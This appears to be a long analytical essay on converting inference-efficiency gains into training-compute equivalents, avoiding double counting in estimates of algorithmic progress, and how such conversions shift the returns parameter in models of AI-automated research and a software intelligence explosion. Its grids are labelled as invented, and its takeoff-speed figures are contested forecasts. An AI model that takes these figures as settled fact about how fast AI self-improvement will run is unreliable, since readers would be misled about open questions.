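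It is also unclear why RL scales so slowly. Ord first pointed to how little a model learns from each operation, but later agreed with a commenter that a constant handicap can't explain it, because that would shift the curve to the right without flattening it. Answers that grow longer during training could flatten it. In DeepSeek's R1 run, they grew roughly linearly from about 500 tokens to about 9,000. If length rises in proportion to the number of training steps, compute rises with the square of the steps, so a hundred times the compute allows only ten times the steps. That alone would halve the slope. Developers could limit this effect by controlling answer length, so the x of 0.5 may partly reflect how OpenAI trained its models in 2024. The commenter guessed that RL would need 1.5 to 2 times as many OOMs as pre-training. On that guess, the million would fall to between 1,000 and 10,000.

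### Measuring a rate for one's own case

A developer can avoid borrowed rates by measuring one. The experiment needs several models from one family, trained on the same data with the same recipe, that differ only in training compute. The developer runs each model on the same questions at several fixed inference budgets. Here is an invented grid of scores:

| Training compute | 10¹⁴ operations per question | 10¹⁵ | 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁷ |
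|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ FLOP | 23% | 33% | 45% | 57% |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 38% | 50% | 62% | 73% |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 55% | 67% | 77% | 85% |

To find the equal-performance curve for a score of 50%, the developer reads off how much inference compute each model needs. The middle model needs 10¹⁵ operations. The smallest reaches 50% between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁷, at about 10^16.4. So 1 OOM less training takes 1.4 OOMs more inference, and x is 1.4. The same number comes from fitting

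ln(p/(1 − p)) = a + t · log₁₀ T + u · log₁₀ I

where p is the score, T is training compute, I is inference compute, and a, t and u are fitted constants. Here t = 0.7, u = 0.5 and x = t/u.

Suppose the developer runs the middle model at 10¹⁵ operations and finds a tenfold saving. The model can now do thinking that used to take 10¹⁶ operations with only 10¹⁵, and it scores 62%. The formula gives an equivalent of 5.2 times the training compute, and a model trained with 5.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP would score 62% at 10¹⁵ operations without the saving. Only the part of the grid between 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁶ matters for this saving. A hundredfold saving would also need the next column.

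Each of the common mistakes changes t or u, and so changes the answer in a predictable direction. The sizes below are illustrative:

| Mistake | Effect | Measured x | Apparent worth of a tenfold saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 1.4 | 5.2× |
| The models with more training compute are newer and have better recipes | t rises to 1.05 | 2.1 | 3.0× |
| The small models are distilled from larger ones | t falls to 0.35 | 0.7 | 27× |
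| The larger models are close to the top of the test | t falls to 0.35 | 0.7 | 27× |
| Inference counted in tokens, when larger models use 3.2× the operations per token | t rises to 0.95 | 1.9 | 3.4× |
| Long answers compared with short ones, without fixing the budget | u falls to 0.25 | 2.8 | 2.3× |
| Any correct attempt counts, though users can't tell which is correct | u doubles to 1 | 0.7 | 27× |

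Underestimating x is the most serious error, because it inflates the equivalent about fivefold. Shen and colleagues ran into the ceiling problem in their chess experiments. The stronger models scored near the maximum on easy puzzles, which reduced their measured gains from RL, so the researchers used only puzzles of intermediate difficulty in the main analysis. They also measured compute in FLOP rather than hours, because running time depends on how efficiently each stage's software uses the chips.

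The grid should be fine enough to show a bend, and the budgets should increase by a constant factor. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on 60 AIME problems. Each extra 500 tokens added 3.2 points between 500 and 2,000 tokens but only 0.9 between 4,000 and 6,000. The gain per 500 tokens fell because 500 tokens is a much smaller proportional increase at the higher budget. Per tenfold increase in tokens, the gain was about 16 points between 500 and 2,000 tokens, 29 between 2,000 and 4,000, and 21 between 4,000 and 6,000. For a fixed benefit from training, x would vary by a factor of 1.8 over this short range and be lowest in the middle.

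*Rethinking Reflection in Pre-Training* (2025) came close to this design with openly published models. It took checkpoints of OLMo-2-32B, which are copies saved during one training run, and gave them school mathematics problems with a deliberate mistake in the working. It plotted the inference compute each checkpoint needed to reach several fixed numbers of correct answers, and that amount fell as training went on. Because all the checkpoints had the same number of parameters, counting tokens and counting operations give the same x. For the same reason, the plot measures only the value of training a fixed-size model on more text, whereas a developer with ten times the compute would normally train a bigger model. The plot also leaves out one checkpoint, which the paper describes as an outlier that distorted the plot.

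Testing the curve on a model that wasn't used to fit it would show whether a point like that is a fluke or a sign that the curve has the wrong shape. The developer leaves one training budget out of the grid, fits the curves to the rest, and predicts how much inference compute the missing model needs to reach a given score. The developer leaves out the whole model because its results at different inference budgets share whatever is odd about it. Roberts and colleagues did something similar when they predicted the scores of their 21 overtrained models from the 85 older ones, which were trained on the same dataset with the same settings. Both versions of their formula predicted scores somewhat higher than the real ones.

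Their grid covered 12 levels of training compute over three OOMs. A company could afford such a grid for models that small but probably not for its largest, so it would have to extrapolate the measured slope up to the scale it cares about. The most useful check is then to fit the smaller models in the grid and predict the score of the largest. If the prediction is too high, the gain from training is shrinking with scale, and the x from the small models will be too high for the big ones unless the gain from longer thinking is shrinking as well.

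## Adding the equivalent to an estimate of algorithmic progress without counting twice

A forecaster who has chosen an exchange rate can convert a year's gain in inference efficiency into a factor of training compute. Multiplying that factor by the year's gain in training efficiency gives the right total only if the two describe different improvements. In published figures they often overlap, and how much depends on which training estimate the forecaster starts from.

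### How people estimate training efficiency

Ho and colleagues' 2024 estimate of about 3× a year is based on the loss on ordinary text. It covers only pre-training, not chain-of-thought prompting or anything else developers do to a finished model. The interval for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to 1.8× to 5.3× a year.

Later estimates use tests of capability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They assumed that a model of capability C scores σ(α(C − D)) on a benchmark of difficulty D, where σ is a sigmoid and α sets its steepness. They then wrote

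C = k · ln F + b

where F is training compute, k measures how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the training recipe. Three families of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, gave an average k of 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year. The weak point is k. The Llama 2 family alone implies 4× a year and the Llama 3.1 family 20×, and the researchers don't know why Llama 3.1 is so different.

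Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, started from METR's time horizon for software tasks, which has doubled about every seven months, a growth rate of 3.3× a year. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, ten times the training compute lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold, so a 3.3-fold increase takes roughly 14 times the effective compute. Growth in actual training compute accounts for about a factor of 4, which leaves 3.5× a year for software.

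The highest figures come from Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each of several scores on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, Scher selected the models that reached it with less training compute than any before them and fitted a line. The median slope is 16× a year, and a weighted average is close to 60×. Scher calls this catch-up progress because it measures how quickly developers match a level that somebody has already reached.

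Catch-up figures can reflect one company's inefficiency rather than progress across the field. Epoch AI gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI released about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and which performed similarly with a fifth of the training compute. Annualized, that fivefold reduction becomes a factor of 5¹², or more than 200 million.

| Estimate | Yearly fall in training compute | Range | Measure of performance |
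|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3× | 1.8–5.3× | Loss on text, 2012–2023 |
| Whitfill and colleagues | 3.5× | 2–37× | Time horizon on software tasks |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6× | 1–50× | 38 benchmarks |
| MIRI | 16× (median) or 60× (weighted average) | 2–200×, around a best guess of 20× | Intelligence Index, 2023–2025 |
| Anson Ho's guide for Epoch AI | 10× | 2–50× | Personal judgement, all training included |

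The last row dates from February 2026 and takes the others into account. Ho adds that the number might change with "what I had for breakfast that morning". The five rows don't measure a single quantity, so a forecaster shouldn't average them.

### Did the curve shift, or did the model move along it?

Some changes lower one kind of compute only by raising the other. To see whether a change is progress, compare an old and a new system with the same score. Suppose the new one needs g OOMs less training compute and s OOMs less inference compute per task, where either number can be negative. An OOM of inference is worth 1/x OOM of training, so the equal-performance curve has shifted left by

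g + s/x

OOMs. If the sum is zero, the developer has only moved along the curve.

For overtraining, g + s/x is zero, because x is defined by the same trade between training and inference compute. Over the full span in Villalobos and Atkinson's survey, training compute rises by 1.2 OOMs and inference compute falls by 0.7, so g is −1.2 and s is 0.7. The average x for that trade is 0.7/1.2, so s/x is 1.2.

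Suppose a change to attention halves the inference compute for a task, while quality and training compute stay the same. Then g is 0 and s is 0.3. At x = 1.18, the curve shifts by 0.26 OOM, so the change is equivalent to using 1.8 times the training compute.

In real cases, training and inference compute can both change. As a check on the 60× figure, Scher compared Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, a reasoning model released seven and a half months later. The newer model took about 11 times less training compute and scored higher. But it generated about 60 million tokens to complete the index's tests, against 8.5 million for the older model, and by Scher's estimates the tests cost $38 to run on the newer model and $3.40 on the older one. So g is 1.04 and s is −1.05. At x = 1.18 the shift is only 0.15 OOM, or 1.4×, compared with 11× from the training figures alone. The true gain is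 somewhat larger because the newer model also scored higher. The costs are also in dollars, while this x counts operations. Still, most of the apparent progress in this pair seems to come from using more inference compute in place of training compute.

The formula needs g and s from the same two systems, and the published series don't provide that. Training-efficiency series follow the models that need the least training compute, even if they are expensive to run, while price series follow the models that are cheapest to run, regardless of training compute. If a small model that generates long chains of thought sets the training record and an overtrained model sets the price record, the product of the two gains doesn't correspond to any system that has been built.

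### Longer thinking that is already in the training figure

The Qwen pair illustrates a general problem with benchmark-based estimates. According to Ho and colleagues' 2025 paper, every model that set a new capability record after October 2024 was a reasoning model. On the paper's scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1, at high effort, 2.28. With k = 0.168, closing that gap through training alone would take exp(0.51/0.168), or about 21, times as much compute.

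Since reasoning models probably used little more training compute than their base models, the calculation attributes nearly all of the 21× to a better recipe. Suppose half of the gain, in OOMs, came from longer thinking, as Ho and Berg estimated for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Then a factor of 4.6 comes from extra inference compute, which moves the model along the curve. If a runtime saving had freed the compute for that thinking, a forecaster who also multiplied by S^(1/x) would count that factor twice.

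This could change the annual rate a lot. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023 and GPT-5 2.4 years later, in August 2025. If the 6× a year includes one 4.6-fold step spread over that period, removing the step leaves about 3× a year. This correction is crude because many reasoning models have no public estimate of training compute, so they may have had less influence on the 6× than on the capability records, and because models after o1 have changed how long they think.

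The time-horizon estimate has the same weakness, since an agent with more tokens can finish longer tasks, as it did in AISI's cybersecurity tests.

Scher scored reasoning models at their highest effort and acknowledges that this trades inference compute for training compute. He considers this a minor concern because a task's inference cost is usually small compared with the budget of someone who wants to misuse a model. That is reasonable for judging who could do something dangerous, but it doesn't help with a runtime saving, which has value only if inference costs matter.

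The 2024 estimate avoids double counting because a model predicting the next token of a fixed text doesn't reason first. It is the best estimate to add a converted saving to, even though it is the oldest and doesn't cover RL.

### Distillation in both columns

DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, shows how far off the estimate can be. According to Epoch AI, it kept 97% of the original BERT's capability with 40% fewer parameters, and training it took 3% of the compute. If we treat 97% as equal capability, g is 1.52 OOMs and s is 0.22, and at x = 1.18 the apparent gain is 51×. But DistilBERT could not have been made without BERT. Training both models took 3% more compute than training BERT alone, and counting all of it reduces the gain to 1.5×.

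A developer that distils many small models from one large one can spread the large model's training compute over all of them, so the right figure may lie between these two. The 51× figure could be right for a newcomer with free access to BERT, but it is wrong for a forecast of the frontier, where somebody has to train the large model first.

Ho and colleagues left known distilled models out of their main 2025 estimate. Including them lowered the central figure slightly, from 6× to 5×. This is only weak evidence that distillation isn't driving the training estimate, because companies rarely disclose distillation. The paper mentions that OpenAI may have distilled o3 partly from GPT-4.5, which would put a distilled model at the frontier.

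Leaving distilled models out of the training series doesn't remove the overlap if they stay in the inference series. Steven Byrnes thinks distillation explains most of the 3× yearly gain in inference efficiency. When a commenter on *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* objected that distillation should be a one-time gain, Byrnes gave a hypothetical example. One developer distills Claude Opus 3.5 into a model with 100 billion parameters, and another distills the better Opus 4.5 into one with 40 billion. If the two small models get the same scores, inference costs 2.5 times less at equal quality, even though the distillation method hasn't improved. The whole saving comes from the better large model, and a forecast of effective compute already includes that model's training compute and its better recipe.

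### One change that cuts both bills

A mixture-of-experts design reduces the arithmetic in both training and inference. Suppose it halves both at equal quality. Then g and s are both 0.3, and at x = 1.18 the curve shifts by 0.56 OOM, a factor of 3.6. Including both savings is correct here because the developer uses less compute in training and also in inference.

Multiplying the two gains counts the inference saving twice if the training gain already reflects it. If a test gives every model the same inference compute per question, the mixture-of-experts model can think twice as long, so a comparison of training compute at equal scores would find the full 3.6×. Multiplying by another 1.8× for the inference saving would wrongly give 6.5×. Before multiplying, a forecaster needs to know whether the training estimate held inference compute fixed. The estimates based on loss did not, and most benchmark-based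 ones let it rise.

Even separate gains may not multiply. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues measured several improvements one at a time and then together. The product of the separate gains over the older LSTM design was 21.7×, but the combined gain was 7.9×. These were all training improvements in small models. Nobody has run the same kind of experiment on a training gain and an inference gain, so multiplying them at full value is an assumption that probably overstates the total.

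### Gains that belong to the chips

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that AI companies regularly find "compute multipliers", changes that deliver the same result for less money, and guessed that they add up to about 4× a year. He included running a model more efficiently on its hardware. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* argues that some of this is double counting.

In one of Byrnes's examples, a company gets 60% of its chips' peak speed in a training run. It buys more chips, the connections between them become a bottleneck, and the figure drops to 40%. Its engineers then bring it back up to 60%, which they might call a 1.5× multiplier. If the company doubled its chips, it now does twice as much arithmetic as before, but a forecaster who multiplies the doubling by 1.5 gets three times as much. A commenter's list of published figures suggests that efficiency work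 in practice has also gone toward offsetting the losses from adding chips. Google reported 46% for its PaLM model in 2022, and Meta reached about 40% for Llama 3.1 in 2024 and 39% for Llama 4 in 2025, on far more chips.

Byrnes's other example is quantization. A company buys chips that support numbers with fewer bits, adapts its model to them and cuts its price 1.3-fold. The chips' specifications list their higher speed at low precision. If the hardware correction uses that speed, dividing by it removes the 1.3×. If the correction uses the speed at the old precision, the 1.3× stays in S as software progress, and a forecast that also includes the new chips' higher speed counts the gain twice.

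How an analyst classifies such gains can considerably change the estimated annual rate of algorithmic progress. Andrej Karpathy's nanochat matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and cost $73 to train, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2 seven years earlier. Byrnes guesses that this 600-fold fall consists of 6× from cheaper hardware, 5× from better learning algorithms, 2.5× from better use of the chips and 8× from better data. The annual rate is 2.5× if all four are counted, 1.9× without hardware, and 1.7× with only algorithms and data.

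### Neither factor has to be constant

All the estimates above describe progress as a rate per year, as if it depended only on time. Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest that much of it depends on the growth in training compute. The Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. The current version of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* puts it at about 77× for training runs of 2017's size and extrapolates a gain of 352× at 2023's scale, even for an early Transformer without later refinements.

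One paper estimates a total gain of 3,360× from 2012 to 2023, or 2.1× a year. Two changes account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and both give larger gains at larger scale: the switch to Transformers and the Chinchilla study's correction to the balance between parameters and data. A 25% change in the gap between the scaling exponents of Transformers and the design they replaced can lower the total to 485× or raise it to 35,860×. Earlier versions of the paper estimated more than 20,000×.

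Measured growth in algorithmic efficiency depends on the baseline, which is awkward for forecasters. If a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers is trained with more compute each year, its efficiency grows 63% a year relative to LSTMs, even though nothing new is invented during the series. Relative to ordinary Transformers, its efficiency stays at twice the baseline.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* works out what this means if training compute stops growing. Using figures from an earlier version of the paper, it reports that efficiency doubled about every 7 months (3.3× a year) as compute grew historically, but would have doubled only about every 13 months (1.9× a year) with compute fixed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. The switch to Transformers still accounts for most of the slower rate.

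Forethought also cites two studies that put the training gain from mixture-of-experts designs at 7× and 20×, whereas Gundlach and colleagues assumed 2×. In both studies, the gain grows with scale. Scale can also reduce a gain. One paper Forethought cites found that filtering the training data helps small runs but hurts when compute is large enough.

Inference gains can also vary. For example, the saving from sparse attention depends on the length of the text. The exchange rate between inference and training compute may change over time. Extrapolating a combined annual figure over several years assumes that all of these stay constant.

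### An annual example

Take 3× a year for training, from the 2024 loss-based estimate, and 3× a year for inference, close to what Gundlach and colleagues found for openly published models. With Jones's Hex rate of x = 1.18, the inference gain is worth 3^(1/1.18), or about 2.5 times the training compute. The combined figure is

3 × 2.5 ≈ 7.6× a year

The 7.6× estimate assumes that the two gains are independent and that developers use the entire inference saving for longer thinking. It isn't a measurement of progress in any actual year, because the training estimate covers 2012 to 2023 and the inference estimate covers April 2024 to November 2025.

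Now suppose that a share d of the inference gain, in OOMs, is distillation, which depends on larger models that the forecast has already counted. Only the rest should enter the product:

3 × 3^((1 − d)/x)

| Share of the inference gain from distillation | x = 1 | x = 1.18 | x = 1.5 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.0× | 7.6× | 6.2× | 5.2× |
| A quarter | 6.8× | 6.0× | 5.2× | 4.5× |
| Half | 5.2× | 4.8× | 4.3× | 3.9× |
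| Three quarters | 3.9× | 3.8× | 3.6× | 3.4× |
| All | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× | 3.0× |

If Byrnes is right that distillation explains most of the gain, the combined rate at x = 1.18 is between 3× and 4.8×. The exchange rate then matters much less, because little of the gain is left to convert. The figures in the top row differ by a factor of 1.7 if none of the gain comes from distillation, and by about 1.15 if three quarters of it does.

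The other assumption also lowers the total. If half of the inference gain comes from distillation and developers use half of what remains to serve more users, the combined rate is 3.8×. If training compute also stops growing and training efficiency improves by only 1.9× a year, the combined rate falls to 2.4×.

Uncertainty about the inference gain is at least as large as any of these corrections. The 90% interval for openly published models on GPQA Diamond was 1.5× to 6.8× a year. With no distillation and x = 1.18, that range alone puts the combined rate between 4.2× and 15×.

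Multiplying a higher training estimate by the same 2.5× would be a mistake because it would count some gains twice. Ho's 10× would become 25×, but the 10× is a guess about all training, including the RL behind reasoning models, and some of the evidence for it comes from benchmarks on which those models thought for longer. Scher's 60× would become about 150×, but the 60× already includes distilled models and longer thinking.

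### What to report

A forecaster who publishes a combined figure should give the two series and the exchange rate with it. For the middle of the table, that means stating that training efficiency rose 3× a year (pre-training only, measured by loss, 2012–2023), that inference efficiency rose 3× a year (openly published models, 2024–2025), and that the combined 4.8× assumes x = 1.18 in operations and that half of the inference gain came from distillation. It would also help to say whether the training estimate includes distilled models, how long the models could think, and what scale of training it covers.

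The main reason to report the inputs as well as their product is that the exchange rate and the share from distillation are the least certain inputs, and a reader can't replace them if only the product appears. Two forecasters could use the same two series but different values for these inputs, and report 7.6× and 3.9×. A reader who saw only those figures might think the forecasters disagree about progress.

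The series are also useful for different questions. A forecaster estimating how many copies of an AI system a fixed number of chips can run needs the unconverted inference gain. For a legal threshold on training compute, the training series matters more. If developers use their savings to serve more users, adding the equivalent would make the threshold look out of date before it is.

The gap between estimates also compounds over time. If two forecasts assume the same growth in real training compute but use software gains of 3× and 7.6× a year, they differ by a factor of 16 after three years, all of it from the converted inference saving.

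## Whether the equivalent belongs in the returns to AI research

The gap between two forecasts with different yearly rates grows steadily when people do the research. When AI systems do it, better software also provides more or better researchers, so the rate can change. Whether it rises or falls depends on the returns parameter, r, the number of times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

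*Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Eth and Davidson, 2025) uses a toy model to show why the threshold is r = 1. One AI researcher runs on a fixed stock of hardware and writes one paper a month. After two papers the software is twice as efficient, so the hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that requires 18, they take three months and four and a half months, so progress slows. If the second doubling instead requires only three papers, it takes a month and a half, and later doublings get shorter still. Taken literally, the model then reaches infinite efficiency after eight months, though physical limits would stop this first.

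In general, each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. At r = 0.7 that is 35% longer, which still allows a 30-fold improvement in about a year if the first doubling takes a month. At r = 3 each doubling takes 63% as long as the last.

Analysts estimate r, the returns to AI research, from historical data by dividing the number of times software efficiency doubled by the number of times cumulative research effort doubled. Epoch AI's estimate for image recognition is 1.4, with a 90% range of 0.8 to 2.4. The numerator in that estimate is training efficiency, so a forecaster who thinks it omits inference gains might convert those gains to training compute and add them to the numerator.

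### What the conversion does to r

Suppose inference efficiency improves by the same factor each year as training efficiency, and the same research effort produces both. In OOMs, the inference gain is worth 1/x of the training gain, so r rises by a factor of

1 + 1/x

At Jones's Hex rate of x = 1.18, the conversion multiplies r by 1.85. An r of 0.7 becomes 1.29, so each doubling takes 15% less time than the last instead of 35% more. The forecast changes from slowing progress to accelerating progress without any new evidence about how hard the research is. At x = 2, r would be 1.05. If half of the inference gain is distillation that the forecast has already counted, r at x = 1.18 is almost exactly 1.

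The condition about research effort is easy to miss. Suppose effort on training doubled once, but effort on training and inference together doubled 1.5 times because companies hired inference engineers quickly. Then r is 1.29/1.5, or 0.86. Epoch AI's proxy for effort was the number of people publishing on computer vision and deep learning, which is probably a poor measure of the work of engineers who write serving software.

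The sum also mixes units. The threshold of 1 assumes that doubling software doubles the research labour the hardware can supply. That is true by definition if software means the number of copies a company can run, but not necessarily if it means effective training compute, because a model trained with twice the effective compute may be worth more or fewer than two copies of the old one. If one doubling of effective training compute is worth d doublings of copies, software doublings speed up when r, measured in training compute, is above 1/d.

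If d is 2, the threshold is 0.5, and the r of 0.7 exceeds it even without inference savings. A forecaster who converts inference savings to training compute and compares the total with 1 implicitly assumes that d is 1.

### Counting in copies instead

Eth and Davidson avoid converting inference savings by measuring software in copies. If new software lets a company run twice as many copies of its AI with unchanged abilities, software has doubled. An improvement in ability counts as a doubling if it helps research as much as twice the copies would. Cutting runtime compute by a factor of S therefore multiplies software by S, and only training gains need converting.

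They don't estimate r for runtime efficiency separately, but argue that it should be close to the training figure because the two kinds of efficiency tend to improve at similar rates. In OpenAI's image-recognition data, runtime efficiency doubled every 15 months and training efficiency every 16. For language models the relationship is looser. A recipe that needs a model Z times smaller and Z times less text cuts runtime compute by a factor of Z and training compute by a factor of Z². Distillation and quantization mainly help runtime.

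Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Houlden, estimates d at 2, between the 1.7 suggested by toy machine-learning experiments and the 2.5 suggested by studies of human productivity. This doubles the 1.4 for image recognition to 2.8. Davidson and Houlden raise that to 4 to account for post-training techniques such as fine-tuning and scaffolding (software that helps a model use tools and work in steps). They then lower it to 3 because experiment compute would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer find easy gains at each new scale of hardware, and to 1.2 because software would be closer to its limits by 2030. Their range is 0.4 to 3.6.

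Their main estimate assumes the whole training gain goes into more capable models. An appendix estimates r for the case where the gains go only into running models more cheaply. They start again from 1.4 and cut it to about 1, because a fourfold gain in training efficiency implies only a two- to fourfold gain at runtime. They then bring it to between 1 and 2 to account for distillation, pruning, quantization, better caching and the use of smaller models for easy tasks.

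Adding the appendix's figure to the main one would count the same training improvement twice. Eth and Davidson note in a footnote that a developer can use a training gain to get a faster model or a more powerful one, but can't count the entire gain toward both. A forecaster can, however, add the full value of efficiency gains that affect only runtime. If these matched the training gain, they would add 1.4 to the 2.8, making 4.2 and raising r by a factor of 1.5 rather than 1.85.

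The higher factor applies only if developers use the saving for longer thinking and this helps research more than running extra copies. In that case, with d = 2 and x = 1.18, each doubling of inference efficiency would be worth d/x, or about 1.7, doublings of copies. The exchange rate can therefore still matter in a count of copies, but only if longer thinking is the best use of the saving.

### Greenblatt's estimate of research labour

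Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher at Redwood Research, has tried to combine the two kinds of gain by asking how much research labour a given algorithmic improvement produces. With a fixed amount of hardware,

labour = (cost reduction)^0.7 × (speed increase)^0.3 × (productivity per token)

The exponent of 0.7 is a penalty for parallel work. Having ten times as many researchers is equivalent to making the original ones only about 5 times (10^0.7) faster, because the larger group duplicates work and has to coordinate. Making researchers faster avoids this penalty, so speed has an exponent of 1 instead of 0.7.

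Greenblatt guessed that halving the compute needed to train a model is about as hard as cutting the cost of running one by a factor of 2^1.25, or 2.4. Cheaper models also run faster, by roughly the cube root of the cost reduction, which raises the exponent relating labour to the cost reduction from 0.7 to 0.8. Since 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, a twofold algorithmic improvement doubles labour. Greenblatt called the exact match a coincidence and thought the 1.25 could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5 to 2.

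This calculation assumes that all research effort goes into cutting cost. Greenblatt expected a company to do somewhat better by putting part of that effort into speed and productivity per token, and guessed that labour would then grow as the algorithmic improvement to the power 1.1. Greenblatt wrote that there was no principled way to derive this exponent, but that the trade-off between inference and training compute might supply something roughly principled. The exchange rate is suited to this because it measures how much a model's work improves when it uses more tokens per task.

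The estimate of r depends heavily on the exponent. Greenblatt's inputs were algorithmic efficiency growing 3.5-fold a year, compute fourfold and effective labour 1.6-fold, with compute supplying 40% of the research input. A corrected version of the calculation gives an r of 0.90 if labour grows in proportion to algorithmic efficiency, and 0.99 with the exponent of 1.1. Greenblatt later accepted Davidson's argument that the exponent is closer to 2, which makes r about 1.8. That revision was based on the value of more capable models. An exchange rate for longer thinking would refine the estimate, but the estimate changed because of a disagreement about d.

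### One tenfold saving, spent once

With S = 10 and Forethought's discounts, there are ten times as many copies working in parallel. Their output scales with their number to the power 0.6, so they do about four times the work of the original group. The pace of software progress scales with labour to the power 0.5, because research also needs experiments and the compute for experiments is fixed. Software progress is therefore about twice as fast.

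The saving could instead be used for longer thinking, which at x = 1.18 is equivalent to about 7 times the training compute. This figure is a multiple of training compute, so it can't be compared directly with the 10 copies or the fourfold labour. With d = 2, it is equivalent to 7², or about 50, copies, which is 10.4 times the labour after the discount.

That figure leaves out how long each step takes. If the model writes tokens no faster than before, a step with ten times the thinking takes ten times as long. The saving allows ten times as many researchers to work at once, each at a tenth of the pace. After the discount, they do 0.4 times the original quantity of work, though at higher quality.

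| Use of a tenfold saving | Research labour | Pace of software progress |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times the copies, same speed | 4.0× | 2.0× |
| Same number of copies, ten times the speed | 10× | 3.2× |
| Longer thinking at x = 1.18, no delay | 10.4× | 3.2× |
| Longer thinking at x = 1.18, steps take ten times as long | 4.1× | 2.0× |
| Longer thinking at x = 2, no delay | 4.0× | 2.0× |

On these assumptions, if longer thinking causes no delay, it is better than running extra copies when d is greater than x. A model can avoid most of the delay by making several attempts in parallel, but the rates measured for sampling are worse than the Hex rate, at 1.45 to 2. If the thinking must be sequential, d has to exceed x/0.6, which is about 2.0 at x = 1.18. That is almost exactly Forethought's guess for d, so neither use has a clear advantage.

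The best use of an inference saving probably varies by task. Extra copies of the model suit work that can be split up, such as checking many small ideas that the model can already check well. Longer thinking suits decisions that affect a lot of later work, such as choosing the next large experiment, where one good plan is worth more than ten mediocre ones. Running the model faster is worth more than either, but many savings, such as those from larger batches, can't make it faster.

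A company can split a tenfold saving, for example by running 3.2 times as many copies that each think 3.2 times as long. Running ten times as many copies that each think ten times as long would take a hundredfold saving. A forecast that multiplies the number of AI researchers by S and also multiplies their effective training compute by S^(1/x) therefore counts the same saving twice.

### The trade-off in Davidson's 2023 model

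An earlier model included a trade-off between training and inference compute. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) simulated how long AI would take to go from being able to automate 20% of cognitive tasks to being able to automate all of them. One parameter caps how far longer thinking can reduce the training needed for full automation. Davidson ranks it seventh in importance for the speed of that transition.

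A company with enough compute to train such a system could also run about ten trillion copies of it, using Davidson's best guesses of 10³⁶ FLOP for training and 10¹⁶ FLOP per second for running each copy. It could instead stop at a smaller training run and use the surplus compute to let the system think for longer. Davidson thinks this could cut the required training run by 1 to 3 orders of magnitude, and including it brings the forecast date forward by about five years.

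Davidson's examples imply different exchange rates. In one, 100 times more thinking time makes up for a training run 10 times smaller, so x is 2. In a footnote, a run 100 times too small still produces the output of a billion fully capable systems, using enough compute to run 100 billion of them, so x is 1. A tenfold reduction in inference compute would be equivalent to 3.2× the training compute at the first rate and 10× at the second.

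*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* objects that the trade-off was "currently turned off in the model" although the results were very sensitive to it. It also cites a theoretical analysis in which the trade-off works for at most about 3 orders of magnitude.

The parameter affects when AI can do all the research, not the returns to that research. For returns, Davidson uses a separate figure of about 1.25 doublings of software for each doubling of cumulative research spending. The 2023 model is cruder here than its successors. It multiplies physical compute by the same software factor whether the compute is used for training or for running AIs. That is correct for a change that halves the compute needed for both, such as a better architecture. But when a change only reduces the compute needed to run AIs, the model also counts it as a training improvement of the same size, without dividing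 by any exchange rate.

### When experiments are the bottleneck

More or better researchers may not help much if they lack the compute to run experiments. Eth and Davidson reply that more efficient software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and that small experiments can predict the results of large ones. OpenAI forecast some of GPT-4's properties from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. Work on prompting and scaffolding also needs little compute.

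The reply is weaker for runtime savings. Greenblatt points out that experiments that run an existing model for a fixed number of steps need less compute as the model becomes more efficient, while experiments that train a model from scratch benefit less. Extra copies also have to share the available experiment compute. If a company uses 20% of its compute to run AI researchers, each researcher has only four times as much compute for experiments as for its own thinking. With ten times as many researchers, each would have a tenth as much for experiments. Making the researchers smarter avoids this, which favours longer thinking over extra copies.

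Epoch AI has estimated how much the bottleneck could lower r, using data on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. Each year, spending on compute grew 3.7-fold, staff 2.3-fold and training efficiency threefold. Compute made up about two thirds of the research input, judging by its share of costs, and labour the rest. Efficiency therefore grew about 0.96 times as fast as the combined input, which makes r about 0.96. If compute stops growing and only labour can expand, r falls to a third of that, or 0.32.

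This is measured in training compute, so with d = 2 it becomes 0.64 in copies. Adding an equal gain in inference efficiency has these effects:

| Compute's share of research input | r without inference gain | Saving spent on copies | Saving spent on longer thinking, x = 1.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59% | 0.81 | 1.21 | 1.49 |
| 67% | 0.64 | 0.96 | 1.18 |
| 75% | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.86 |

The shares of 59% and 75% are the ends of Epoch AI's range. In the middle row, r is above 1 only if the exchange rate x is below about 1.7. In the other rows, r is on the same side of 1 whichever way the developer uses the saving. Since d is a guess and distillation would shrink the added gain, a precise value of x would settle the question only in a narrow range of cases.

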